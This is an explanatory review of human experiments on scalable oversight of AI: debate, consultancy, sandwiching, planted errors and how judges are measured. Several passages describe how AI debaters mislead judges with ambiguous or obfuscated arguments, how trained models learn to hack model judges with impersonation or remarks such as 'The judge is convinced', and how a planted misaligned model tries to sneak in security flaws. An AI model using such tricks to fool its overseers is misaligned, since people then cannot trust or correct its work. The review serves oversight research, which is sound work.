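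On the exam questions, people working alone were right 57.2% of the time, the model scored 65.6% at best, and people using the model scored 75.4%. On the timed reading questions, the corresponding figures were 48.6%, 66.9% and 76.8%. Pooling the participants' answers raised the assisted scores to 78.0% and 86.0%, still below the estimated expert scores of 90.0% and 93.5%. By these figures, a person and an unreliable model did better together than either did alone, although other researchers have since reanalysed the result.

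The participants learned to trust the model on isolated facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They also asked about each answer in a separate conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself. These tactics often failed when the participants couldn't check a plausible claim. When their pooled answer to an exam question had the highest possible confidence, it was wrong 19% of the time.

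Bowman and colleagues call this a relaxed version of sandwiching. Participants could talk to the model but could not retrain it, and published answer keys replaced live experts. After each question, they saw the correct answer, so they could learn which tactics worked. Someone supervising a model on questions that nobody can answer would not have that feedback.

The most telling difficulty was that a capability gap depends as much on who the judges are as on the questions. On the exam questions, one person working alone scored 84%, while the others averaged 57%. On the reading questions, another scored 89%, while the others averaged 49%. Both also beat the model. The researchers excluded them because they did not count as the non-experts the study required. This was reasonable, but it removed the people the model was least likely to help and left only four people per task.

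### A real difference in skill

Researchers at New York University tried to study judges who lacked a skill altogether. They hired five people who could not program and showed them a piece of code, an input and two possible outputs. The judges had to decide which output was correct. They were helped by either two models debating or a single consultant, and could also search the web. The correct output came from a public collection of programming problems, and GPT-4 generated a plausible wrong one.

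The team dropped the project after two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies on four questions. In the first, which used fairly easy problems, GPT-4 Turbo could not argue competently for the wrong answer. In the second, which used harder problems and Claude 3 Opus, both sides made too many mistakes. Claude also refused to help when its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, so the researchers had to remove those hints. They gave the dishonest side a doctored step-by-step record of the code running, to make its false claims more concrete, but the model still made obvious mistakes. The judges hardly used the search engine and visited less than one website per session on average.

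In these pilots, judges did so well in consultancy that the researchers concluded the test wasn't valid, so they didn't treat the result as evidence against debate. An expert consultant who argues for a wrong answer should fool a non-programmer fairly often. The researchers thought a model without the usual safety training might have lied better. Before comparing protocols, any study of this kind would do well to confirm, as these researchers did, whether the AI can mislead the judge when nobody argues back.

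Khan and colleagues had run into the same problem with exam questions. Models defending a wrong answer often conceded, or admitted the errors they had slipped into their own solutions. Stories avoid this problem because a long narrative nearly always contains a few lines that seem to support the wrong answer. Hidden text therefore became popular partly because it suited the models of the time, rather than because it was the best test of oversight.

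### Why the reading results may not carry over

Judges in a hidden-text experiment lack information, but they can reason about it as well as anyone once they have it. A single well-chosen quote may be enough. Khan and colleagues' analysis of judges' mistakes is consistent with this. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen poor quotes. In 74% of the consultancies that they got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Faulty logic by the judge contributed to only 2% of the wrong verdicts in debates and 4% in consultancies.

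The reading task therefore hardly tests whether judges can follow reasoning that is too hard for them, which is the main worry about an AI that thinks better than its supervisors. For example, a non-programmer can read the decisive line of code without realizing that it is decisive. A second AI can point to the line, but this helps only if the judge can understand the explanation.

The verified quotes are another reason for caution. Khan and colleagues note that without them a dishonest debater could make up a version of the story in which its answer is right. They expect debates on other subjects to need their own forms of evidence, such as simulators for mathematics or experimental data for physics. But understanding what a simulation shows is harder for a judge than understanding a line from a story. Some expertise may not fit into a quote. A doctor who has looked at thousands of scans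 may be right about the next one without being able to say which detail settles it. Michael and colleagues list this sort of knowledge, learned from many examples, among the open problems for debate.

Debates on harder material have gone differently. When people debated counterintuitive physics problems for OpenAI, dishonest debaters could use obfuscated arguments, which Michael and colleagues did not find to be a significant problem in debates about stories. The physics debates also had a more rigid structure, with no verified quotes and no questions from the judge, so the subject may not fully explain the difference. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of the researchers behind the New York University reading debates also says that Google DeepMind got no positive results for debate on exam-style tasks with weaker models as judges.

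Hiding text from the judge can still be useful, because people who supervise an AI agent rarely see everything it has done. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* suggests hiding some of an agent's actions from the judge to imitate human limits. The results from reading tasks are quite relevant to a supervisor who gets two competing summaries of an agent's work, with extracts from the log, but they are much weaker evidence about a supervisor who reads the whole log and doesn't understand it.

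### When models catch up with the experts

Sandwiching needs experts who are better than the model, and there are fewer of them as models improve. In 2022, for example, the model that Bowman and colleagues used got at most 66.9% of the timed reading questions right, well below the estimate for human readers. In Khan and colleagues' 2024 tests, GPT-4 Turbo was given the story and chose the correct one of two answers 92.5% of the time. Careful human readers had scored 89% on a similar set of questions, though Khan and colleagues expected people to score higher on the questions in their own tests.

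Sandwiching has a serious problem once the model is as good as the experts, because a disagreement between them no longer shows that the model is wrong. Suppose experts are right 90% of the time, the model is right 95% of the time, and their errors on two-option questions are independent. When they disagree, the model is right about two times in three. Hidden-text experiments avoid this problem because a reader does not have to be cleverer than the model to know what happens in a story.

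A 2026 study by Shi and colleagues suggests that it is already hard to find people who can correct a model where it fails. Unassisted raters' pooled answers were right on only about 36% of the items that the model got wrong. This evidence is indirect, since the study did not test whether the best specialists would have done better. But researchers who wanted people to write an answer key for those items would have needed better judges, who would probably have been more expensive.

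Errors in the key also shrink the measured difference between protocols. Suppose the key is right with probability k on two-option questions, and its errors are unrelated to the judges' errors. A judge who is right with probability a will agree with the key with probability ka + (1 − k)(1 − a). The measured difference between two protocols is the true difference multiplied by 2k − 1. A ten-point advantage would be measured as eight points if the key is 90% accurate, and as five points if it is 75% accurate. At 75%, the study needs roughly four times as many questions to detect the advantage as it would with a perfect key.

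The problem is worse if experts and judges share a misconception, because a protocol that talks judges out of the mistake will then score lower. Even the reading questions have some disputable official answers. The debaters in Michael and colleagues' study, who had read the stories, rated the official answer as completely arguable 10% of the time and as wrong 3% of the time. From those ratings, the researchers estimated that the best possible score was about 92.5%.

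### Planted errors, checkable problems and late answers

When no expert can supply the answer, experimenters can sometimes create it themselves by inserting a mistake into work they trust and seeing whether the judges find it. The experimenters know what the mistake is, even if they could not have produced the original work. UK AISI proposes a demanding version for programming, in which people use an AI coding tool and researchers sometimes replace its usual model with a misaligned one. That model tries to add security flaws or sabotage the work, and the researchers measure how often it succeeds without detection.

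The value of such a test depends on how closely the planted errors resemble the ones that matter. An error planted by a researcher may be easier or harder to spot than one made by a model. The original work may also contain flaws that nobody has noticed, and a judge who finds one will be wrongly scored as raising a false alarm. Planted errors are therefore better for comparing two ways of auditing the same work than for estimating how many real errors an auditor would miss.

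Problems with a formal check avoid most of these difficulties. Anyone can find out what a program outputs by running it, and a proof checker can confirm a proof that few mathematicians could follow. The answer key stays correct however capable the AI becomes, and the judge's lack of skill is real. The experimenters only have to keep the judge from running the check. The New York University design would be worth trying again with models that can argue well for a wrong answer.

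The drawback is that these tasks least need human judges, and success on them may not carry over to fuzzier tasks. UK AISI wants a benchmark for research advice, and evidence that scores on it do not simply rise with progress on tasks that can be checked automatically.

Nobody can look up or leak the answers to questions about the future. Experimenters could ask which of two drug trials will succeed, let two AIs debate it and wait for the results. But the AIs don't know the answer either, so the judge is weighing their reasoning rather than trying to extract a fact they know. Luck also adds noise to the scores. If the better-supported prediction comes true 70% of the time, the same formula applies with k at 0.7. A ten-point improvement in how often judges pick the better-supported side shows up as four points, and the study needs about six times as many questions as it would with a perfect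 answer key. The models may also be out of date by the time the answers arrive.

Researchers could shorten the wait by using a finished but unpublished experiment. If only the AI may read the data, this becomes another hidden-text study, with material closer to real research than a science fiction story. It still would not test a gap in reasoning skill. Problems with formally checkable answers look like the best option for that at present, and researchers could occasionally use predictions to test whether the findings hold in messier subjects.

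### Questions with no agreed answer

Some questions have no answer that an expert, proof checker or future event could confirm, such as how a city should weigh cheaper housing against quieter streets. *Empirical Progress on Debate* argues that a truthful AI would not settle such questions. People may ask for something other than what they want, and more thought might change what they think they want. People also value different things, so debaters need to know something about the person they are addressing to tell which arguments are relevant.

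The talk proposes an experiment called specification sandwiching. A person starts with a rough statement of what they want, and an AI helps them think it over and write a better one. The person's later self takes the place of the expert. The process has worked if they conclude that they were mistaken at first and that the new statement is better. The speaker accepts that an AI could manipulate someone into saying this, so the proposal depends on research into when people's later approval is trustworthy. It has no results so far.

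Experimenters can measure some things without deciding which side is right. They can vary something that should not matter, such as which side speaks first, and see whether the verdicts change. If 50% of people favour a housing plan when its defender speaks first and 60% when its defender speaks last, the order changes the verdict of at least one person in ten. Experimenters can also test the factual beliefs behind a verdict, such as how many homes the plan would add, since factual questions have answers. And they can ask people again a week later, once those people have heard the best objection to their view.

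Michael and colleagues raise a subtler danger, that debaters might get a judge to accept a framing of the question that leads to an answer against the judge's own interests. Experimenters could test for this by assigning each participant's interests through a private payment formula, such as $2 for every home that a plan adds, minus $1 for every noise complaint. They could then calculate the best plan for each participant, and a protocol would fail if it steered someone toward a different one. This would show whether people can hold on to a goal while an AI argues with them, but the experimenter would have chosen that goal for them.

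## The AI's part: human actors, prompted models and trained models

In an oversight experiment, a person or a model must play the AI that the judge supervises. Researchers have used people, models instructed to argue for a particular answer, and models trained to win the judge's approval. Only a trained model reproduces the pressure that worries alignment researchers. A person or an instructed model uses whatever arguments seem convincing, but a model in training makes many thousands of attempts, and the training strengthens whatever the judge rewarded, which can include tricks nobody would have thought to try.

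People are still useful for testing protocols that no model can carry out yet, and instructed models let researchers change one feature of an argument and see how that affects the verdicts.

### What human debaters found

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI that included Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano had people debate puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. One puzzle was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. An honest debater defended the right answer, and a dishonest one defended a worse answer. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate.

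The team had first planned a larger study, in which crowd workers would read the transcripts and the researchers would compare their accuracy with that of people who had read no arguments or only a single explanation. They dropped this plan partly because they expected crowd workers to rush. But the debates also failed with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them, so a bigger sample would only have measured the failure more precisely. The team instead worked with a small group, changed the rules when a dishonest debater found a way to win, and tried again.

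In free-form debates, dishonest debaters dodged awkward questions by claiming not to understand them. They also broke the problem down in a misleading way, using statements that were individually true. The team responded by making the debates recursive. Each debater supported an answer with smaller claims, the opponent objected to some of them, and the next round covered only one of the disputed claims. At the end, the judge had to settle one narrow disagreement.

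The recursive rules exposed a problem with ambiguous language. Suppose a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater says that three lie between 0 and 5, and two between 5 and 10. The debater lists 2, 3 and 5 if the opponent attacks the first half, or 5 and 7 if the opponent attacks the second. Each half is true on some reading of "between", but together they count 5 twice.

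This trick is easy to explain when the subject is prime numbers. In one of the physics debates, the phrase "the displacement due to the iceberg" could include or exclude the air trapped in the ice, and the dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited the step being challenged. Explaining the switch to a judge took more than the 250 characters a debater had. The judge couldn't rule against everyone who was ambiguous, because honest debaters were sometimes ambiguous too.

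### Cross-examination and hidden flaws

The team introduced cross-examination to deal with ambiguity. A debater may question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has no information about which step will be attacked later, so it can't tailor its definition to the attack. In the example, it has to say whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the range excludes 5, the second half of the claim is false, because only 7 is left. If the range includes 5, the honest debater can show that the two halves overlap.

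Without this rule, an honest debater under perfect play can win on any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation takes (a class called PSPACE). The rule extends this to problems whose solutions are too long to write down in full (NEXP).

Researchers can easily copy a model by saving the transcript up to some point and running the model again from there, as often as they like, but they can't do this with a person. One of the OpenAI team's substitutes used teams of two. A partner who had only the debater's earlier notes answered the same question, and the other team won if it could tell which answer came from the partner. Readers of the proposal pointed out that a losing team could ask for this test and win half the time by guessing, and that honest partners could fail it just by understanding an obscure question differently.

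AISI notes that more recent debates between people, such as those run by Michael and colleagues, left out cross-examination, and it asks whether human experiments can reproduce the benefit of cross-examination. Part of the difficulty disappears if models debate and people only judge. Researchers would then need to find out whether judges understand what an inconsistent answer from a debater's copy implies.

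Barnes and Christiano described a harder problem, obfuscated arguments, in *Debate update* (2020). Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument with 1,000 steps, of which one is wrong, and neither side knows which. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false, but if the rules allow a challenge to only one step, the chance of picking the wrong step is 1 in 1,000. Cross-examination doesn't help, because the dishonest debater doesn't know where the flaw is, and an earlier copy of the debater wouldn't either. The judge also can't reject every long argument that the opponent calls suspicious, because a dishonest debater could call a sound argument suspicious too.

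These findings are about the rules of debate and don't depend on who is debating. Anyone who designs a protocol now has to explain how it deals with ambiguity and obfuscation, and prover-estimator debate is an attempt to do so. But the OpenAI experiments can't show how often a model would use either trick, or how many judges would be fooled by it. People also debate slowly, so a study with human debaters produces few transcripts. Michael and colleagues' 19 participants produced 250 sessions, not counting those in which GPT-4 argued.

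### Models told to argue a side

When models debate, researchers can run the same debate twice and change one thing, which is almost impossible with people. Liu and colleagues did this in their study of detective stories. For each of four stories, models wrote a plain debate in which each side set out the facts, argued its case and replied to the other. A model then used one of four rhetorical devices to rewrite the argument and rebuttal of one side, either the one accusing the culprit or the one accusing an innocent suspect. Neither side could invent evidence. Each participant judged one debate.

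If judges split evenly on the plain version of a debate, the overall effect of 8.6 percentage points would give the side that used the device about 59% of the verdicts. Moving the device to the other side would therefore change each side's share by about 17 points.

The study's design makes this figure hard to apply to real debates. The researchers had screened the rewritten debates for their effect on model judges. The version meant to test length alone also contained an extra supporting reason, so people who found it more convincing were not necessarily mistaken.

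A more serious limitation is that the researchers left the opponent's turns unchanged, so the opponent rebutted the plain argument rather than the rewritten one. Supporters of debate hope that an opponent will expose jargon or bad logic, but the opponent in this experiment had no chance to. The result is good evidence that judges are susceptible to these devices, but weaker evidence that debate fails to protect judges from them.

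Noticing the device may help judges resist it. The 88 participants who correctly identified which side had used one chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But the researchers asked about this only after the verdict, and people who had already voted against a side may have been more willing to call it biased. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. There were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so this could reflect differences between the stories.

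Prompted models have another weakness as stand-ins for a dangerous AI. Developers train them to be truthful, so a model told to defend a false claim may drift toward its opponent's position and restate it in different words. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* dealt with this by requiring each debater to keep to one consistent line of reasoning. This keeps the two positions distinct, but it also rules out some of the evasions that made human debaters so hard to beat.

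Khan and colleagues partly approximated training by picking the most persuasive of 16 drafts. If a trick appears in 2% of drafts, a set of 16 will include it 28% of the time, so picking the most persuasive draft could make the trick up to 14 times as common. A trick that appears once in 100,000 drafts will almost never be among the 16, but it can appear during a long training run, which can then make the model use it routinely.

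### Models trained to win

To see whether training teaches a model to mislead, researchers have to know the correct answers and compare the model's answers before and after training. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right. Judges accept 45 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones, for an approval rate of 60%. After training, the model still gets 50 right, but judges now accept 47 of the right answers and 25 of the wrong ones. Approval has risen to 72%, which looks like progress to a developer without an answer key, but the chance that a judge accepts a wrong answer has risen from 30% to 50%.

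Wen and colleagues reported a pattern like this in 2024. Their study is still the obvious template for a larger one, because it combined actual model training with human participants. Since the later critique, though, it is more useful as a guide to study design than as evidence for its findings. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also cites a 2024 study by Rein, which used human feedback to train models that debated code in front of judges with no coding experience. The findings were mostly negative.

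Cost is one reason to train against a model judge instead of human judges. A training run that used 100,000 human verdicts, at ten minutes each, would take almost 17,000 hours of judging. At the $18 an hour that Liu and colleagues paid, that would cost $300,000, not including the cost of testing the trained model.

Several experiments from 2026 used models as judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a model called Alice to produce solutions that a judge model would accept. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task properly.) In the simplest version, the judge saw only Alice's solution. In a second version, a critic called Bob criticized the solution before the judge decided, and in a third, Alice could also reply to Bob.

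Bob argues as strongly as possible against the solution, whether or not it is correct. According to the researchers' summary, Bob may even lie, because the training is meant to improve only Alice's first turn. In most human debate experiments, by contrast, the judge chooses between two answers, each with its own advocate.

The researchers compared the judge's verdicts with the truth using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one who does no better than chance. It can show failures that accuracy doesn't. If 90 of 100 solutions are right and the judge accepts all 100, the judge is 90% accurate but can't tell right solutions from wrong ones, and the coefficient is 0.

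When Alice faced the judge alone, training produced crude attempts at judge hacking, including impersonation and remarks such as "The judge is convinced". The researchers repeated the experiment with a weakened judge, whose verdicts were much less robust than the standard judge's when Bob had the last word. Letting Alice reply helped the weakened judge more, and its verdicts then got worse at about the same rate as the standard judge's had with Bob alone, though from a lower starting point. The researchers call this tentative support for extra turns. Debate seems to have slowed the hacking but did not stop it.

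Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, similarly argues that training a model on its own verdicts, with no answer key, fails because those verdicts do not reliably track whether an answer is correct. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker model judge made answers to math problems more accurate, but the debaters also learned to hack the judge, which measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed.

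None of this shows how a trained model would affect people. Few human judges would accept a solution because it included a statement that the judge was convinced. The natural next step is to train a model against a model judge and then test it on people who had no part in the training. The result is easy to interpret if those people are misled, but if they are not, either people are robust or the model has learned tricks that work only on other models. To find out which, researchers would have to collect human verdicts on the trained model's output, update the model judge to match them, and train again.

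### Average-case and worst-case tests

Most experiments measure how well judges do on average, on questions the experimenters chose. A trained model could look for the questions and arguments on which judges do worst. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata address this problem in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026). According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they show that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue that a protocol has to work in the worst case, over all the claims an adversary could steer the debate toward. They suggest diverse juries as a possible remedy.

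Suppose judges are wrong about 1% of claims. A debater who must defend randomly chosen claims will benefit from an error about once in 100 debates. But if a debater can choose among 100 ways to support a false answer, each with an independent 1% chance of misleading the judge, the chance that at least one works is 63%. With 500 ways, it is over 99%. The debater still has to discover which one works, but training on the judge's verdicts is a way to find out. Recursive debate adds to the danger because the debaters help decide which small claim the judge finally sees.

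By this standard, the study of scientific discoveries is an average-case test, as its authors acknowledge, because its debaters argued for fixed statements. Liu and colleagues' study is somewhat closer to the worst case because one side tried to exploit the judge, but nobody searched for the arguments that would work best on people.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes a way to get some worst-case protection from an average-case measurement. It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions and that nobody knows which ones. In the proposed debate, one AI argues to the judge that a statement is true, and the other tries to refute it and may also tamper with some of the answers the judge would give. A statement that survives should not depend on a few mistaken verdicts. Experiments would establish the limit on the judge's errors, but that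 limit holds only for questions like those in the experiment, and an AI might escape it by steering the debate toward unfamiliar questions.

A direct worst-case test would let an attacker, human or model, choose the questions, see the verdicts and try again. It needs one group of judges for the search and a new group to retest the most successful argument, because that argument will have won partly by luck. Suppose an attacker tries 100 useless arguments on 20 judges each, and the judges pick each side half the time whatever they read. The best of the 100 will win about 78% of its verdicts by chance. If the search finds nothing, the researchers should report how long the attacker tried and how many verdicts it saw, since a short search would miss most weaknesses.

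### How quickly the results age

Human experiments take time to plan, run and publish, and models change in the meantime. The study of scientific discoveries used Claude Opus 4.5 for its debaters. Anthropic released that model on 24 November 2025, more than ten months before the paper appeared in October 2026.

Evidence of a weakness keeps most of its value as models improve, because judges who fall for a weak model's arguments will probably fall for a stronger model's too. Evidence of safety doesn't carry over to stronger models in this way. GPT-4 consultants fooled Michael and colleagues' judges only 13% of the time in 2023, but that figure is no guide to how often a current model would. In debate, the effect of using a stronger model is harder to predict, because it also argues better for the honest side. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as the debaters became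 more persuasive.

Researchers can keep a study useful for longer by reusing its transcripts. If judges are right 75% of the time with last year's debater model and 65% with this year's, the new model may be more misleading, or the new participants may be less careful. If the new participants also judge some of last year's debates and again get 75% right, the model is the more likely cause of the drop. This check requires a few hundred extra verdicts but no new transcripts.

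## Comparison groups, prior beliefs and what counts as improvement

Judges can do better with an AI's help than alone and still do worse than if they had deferred to it, meaning accepted its answers without checking them. A protocol that can't beat deference is hard to call oversight. Suppose judges get 77 of 100 two-option questions right with an AI's help, similar judges get 55 right alone, and the AI's own answers are right 80 times. The judges with help accept 72 of the AI's 80 right answers and reject 5 of its 20 wrong ones, so they would get 80 right if they accepted every answer.

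Assisted judges can be compared with unaided judges, to see whether the AI helped, or with deference, meaning always accepting the AI's answer, to see whether the judges improved on it. Let q be the share of the AI's answers that are right, c the share of its wrong answers that judges correct, and s the share of its right answers that judges reject. On two-option questions, the judges' accuracy is q(1 − s) + (1 − q)c, which is higher than deference's accuracy of q only if c/s is greater than q/(1 − q). In the example, the judges corrected 25% of the wrong answers and rejected 10% of the right ones, a ratio of 2.5, but they needed a ratio above 4. They would need a ratio above 19 if the AI were right 95% of the time, and above 99 if it were right 99% of the time.

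However, a judge can be worth having even if they are less accurate than deference to the AI. Suppose an AI gives 990 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and a judge rejects 20 of the right answers and catches 5 of the wrong ones. The judge makes 975 correct decisions, compared with 990 for deference, but halves the number of errors that get through. If the errors are acts of sabotage and a rejected answer only means an hour of rework, the judge is worth having. So it helps if a study reports c and s separately as well as overall accuracy.

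### Two kinds of consultancy

Researchers compare debate with consultancy partly because it is unclear what deferring to the AI would mean in a debate, where the debaters argue for opposing answers. In consultancy, a single AI argues for an assigned answer. If that answer is right half the time, a judge who always defers scores 50% no matter how much the AI knows, and any judge who scores higher has told some good arguments from bad ones. The consultant also argues for wrong answers as often as right ones, so researchers can measure how judges handle each.

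This design has a weakness, which is that few people would use an AI that was wrong half the time. In *open consultancy*, the AI argues for whichever answer it thinks is right, as an ordinary assistant does. A judge who always defers to the AI is then as accurate as the AI alone, and that accuracy may be very high. *Confirmation bias* describes a stricter version, proposed by Roger in 2024, in which training also rewards the AI for convincing the judge. The researchers used the version without this training and still found it hard to beat. They also knew of no published test in which any protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant.

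Judges can also see the evidence without any arguments, as in Parrish and colleagues' reading experiments. This comparison shows whether the arguments add anything to the facts. A debate could beat consultancy just because two AIs together mention more facts than one does.

### How deference can pass for oversight

In Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment, people working with an unreliable model outscored both the model and people working alone, so they seem to have done better than they would have by simply accepting its answers. To examine how they did it, *Confirmation bias* reanalysed conversations about 399 exam questions. Participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. The pattern also appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, but not on the reading questions.

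The researchers suggest that participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. In a hypothetical case, someone who knows 30% of the answers and guesses the others will score 65% on two-option questions. If the model is right 70% of the time on every kind of question, the two together will score 79%, well above either alone. But the person would have accepted whatever the model told them on every question outside their own knowledge, without checking any of it. If the model improves to 95%, the two together will score 96.5%, only 1.5 points more than the model alone.

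The reanalysis doesn't prove that participants did this. People probably send more messages about harder questions, which they are also more likely to get wrong, so the figures cannot show that questioning the model was useless. The paper claims only that the strategy may explain some of the gain.

The researchers ran two experiments to rule the strategy out, using topics that participants were unlikely to know: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In the preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, discussed them with GPT-3.5 Turbo and then answered again. Half first read the model's arguments for both options. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four.

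The extended version of *Confirmation bias* reports that participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards. Without an AI-alone comparison, this would have looked like a 16-point success. But always accepting the model's answer would have scored 75%, and the shortfall was statistically significant. Participants corrected 72 of the model's 192 wrong answers, or 38%, so they must have replaced about 18% of its right answers with wrong ones. The first rate is about twice the second, but it needed to be more than three times as high to beat deference, because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong. The 38% also overstates how well participants checked the model's answers, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model itself argued for the right answer during the conversation.

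Participants who read arguments for both sides scored 73%, and those who did not scored 69%, but the paper found no overall benefit from the arguments. An exploratory analysis found that they helped when the model's answer was wrong.

The main experiment gave people far more time, with 106 freelancers working through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants stated how likely each answer was, read GPT-4's answer, revised their estimate, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using generative AI, and gave a final estimate. They knew the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also got a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

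The research questions did not help. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time, and those without them 74%. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so participants did no better than if they had accepted every answer unread. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, specialists thought only 39% of the suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer. In the first of two recruitment waves, the research questions seemed to make participants slightly less accurate. This effect disappeared in the second wave, in which the researchers changed the instructions and paid a bonus for correct answers.

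Ten other people researched the questions without an AI answer to start from, and they also averaged 73%. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main experiment, and two others scored 50% and 58%. The two high scores show that it was often possible to find the right answer, but ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answer lowers good researchers' scores.

### More research, more confidence in wrong answers

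After researching online, participants in both groups were more confident in the AI's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Many said they had found nothing to contradict it. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and give too much weight to evidence for what one already believes.

It's reasonable to trust an answer more after a search finds no evidence against it. Suppose someone gives an AI's answers a 75% chance of being right, and a search exposes 40% of its wrong answers without ever casting doubt on a right one. Their confidence in an answer should rise to 83% if the search finds nothing and drop to zero if it exposes an error. Their average confidence in the wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to 50%. Someone who weighs evidence correctly can become more confident in a particular wrong answer, but not in wrong answers on average.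 The participants did become more confident in wrong answers on average, so they were probably treating weak support as strong.

The paper warns that its null results apply to the simple protocols and settings it tested and are little evidence of how promising scalable oversight is in general. The experiments used only two-option questions and non-expert judges, and did not include multi-round debates. The comparison itself does carry over to other settings, since any protocol can look good next to unaided judges if the AI is usually right.

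### When a person and an AI beat the better of the two

The same problem is common outside alignment research. *Confirmation bias* summarises a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which pooled the results of 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the person alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. This loss was not clear in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone.

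Within that average, combinations tended to do worse than the better partner alone on decisions, and better when the task was to create something. They also tended to beat both partners when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. The second pattern fits the ratio above, because a better AI makes fewer errors for the person to correct and gives more right answers that the person could wrongly change. Scalable oversight mostly involves decisions made by people who know less than the AI, and combinations tended to do worse under both of those conditions.

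Later results are mixed. In the 2026 study by Shi and colleagues, rules for choosing between a human's answer and a model's did slightly worse than the better source alone. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites a 2025 study by Abels and Lenaerts in which groups that mixed people and language models outperformed groups of only people or only models. The models were individually more accurate, but people's answers varied more. Pooling many answers differs from asking one person to overrule one AI because it can benefit from varied errors without anyone having to spot which answer is wrong.

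### Judges who already hold a view

In the studies so far, the judges knew little about the questions. Two studies of debate instead recruited judges who already had opinions, and measured those opinions before the AIs said anything.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* screened 650 people to find 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These 68 people judged whether factual claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. They gave a first verdict, spent three rounds with either one GPT-4o consultant or two GPT-4o debaters, whom they could question, and then gave a final verdict. Across both groups, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

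*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used less familiar subjects, including mirror molecules and supersonic aircraft. The researchers first asked each participant a general question, such as whether anyone has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and then a more specific one, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. A person who believes that such aircraft never existed will probably get the specific question wrong too. Each participant judged one debate or one consultancy.

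| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| COVID-19 claims, sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Discoveries, right general belief | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
| Discoveries, wrong general belief | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |

The studies appear to disagree about who benefits most from debate. The COVID-19 researchers report that people with mainstream views ended 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy. Sceptics ended 4.7 points higher with debate, which was not statistically significant. In the discoveries study, people with the wrong general belief gained most from debate.

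But debate raised accuracy by 7 points in both COVID-19 groups (top two rows). Its advantage over consultancy differed between the groups because consultancy made people with mainstream views less accurate and sceptics more accurate. It isn't obvious why, and the difference may be partly chance. If each session counted as independent, the 95% interval for the difference between the two advantages would run from about −2 to 23 points. The true interval is wider because each judge took part in several sessions.

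The "wrong" beliefs also differed between the studies. COVID-19 sceptics started out almost as accurate on the specific claims as everyone else. In the discoveries study, people with the wrong general belief started at 20% accuracy in the debate group, partly because the researchers had written the questions so that the general belief pointed toward the wrong answer. Those judges would have risen to 50% if they had dropped their first answer and flipped a coin, and debate raised them to 44%. The gain shows that debate weakened a false belief, but not that these judges could then recognise the truth.

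### Comparing one change with another

In the discoveries study as a whole, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people in the main debate group and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 in consultancy. The rise was statistically significant (p = 0.028 after adjustment for the number of tests), and the fall was not (p = 1.0). The researchers conclude that debate improves accuracy, whereas consultancy does not. A significant change in one group and none in the other cannot establish the stronger claim that debate works better than consultancy.

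To compare two protocols, researchers have to test the difference between their gains. In an invented example, one group gains 12 points, with a 95% interval from 1 to 23, and another gains 6, with an interval from −5 to 17. Only the first gain is significant, but the difference between them is 6 points, with an interval from about −10 to 22, so there is no good evidence that the groups differ.

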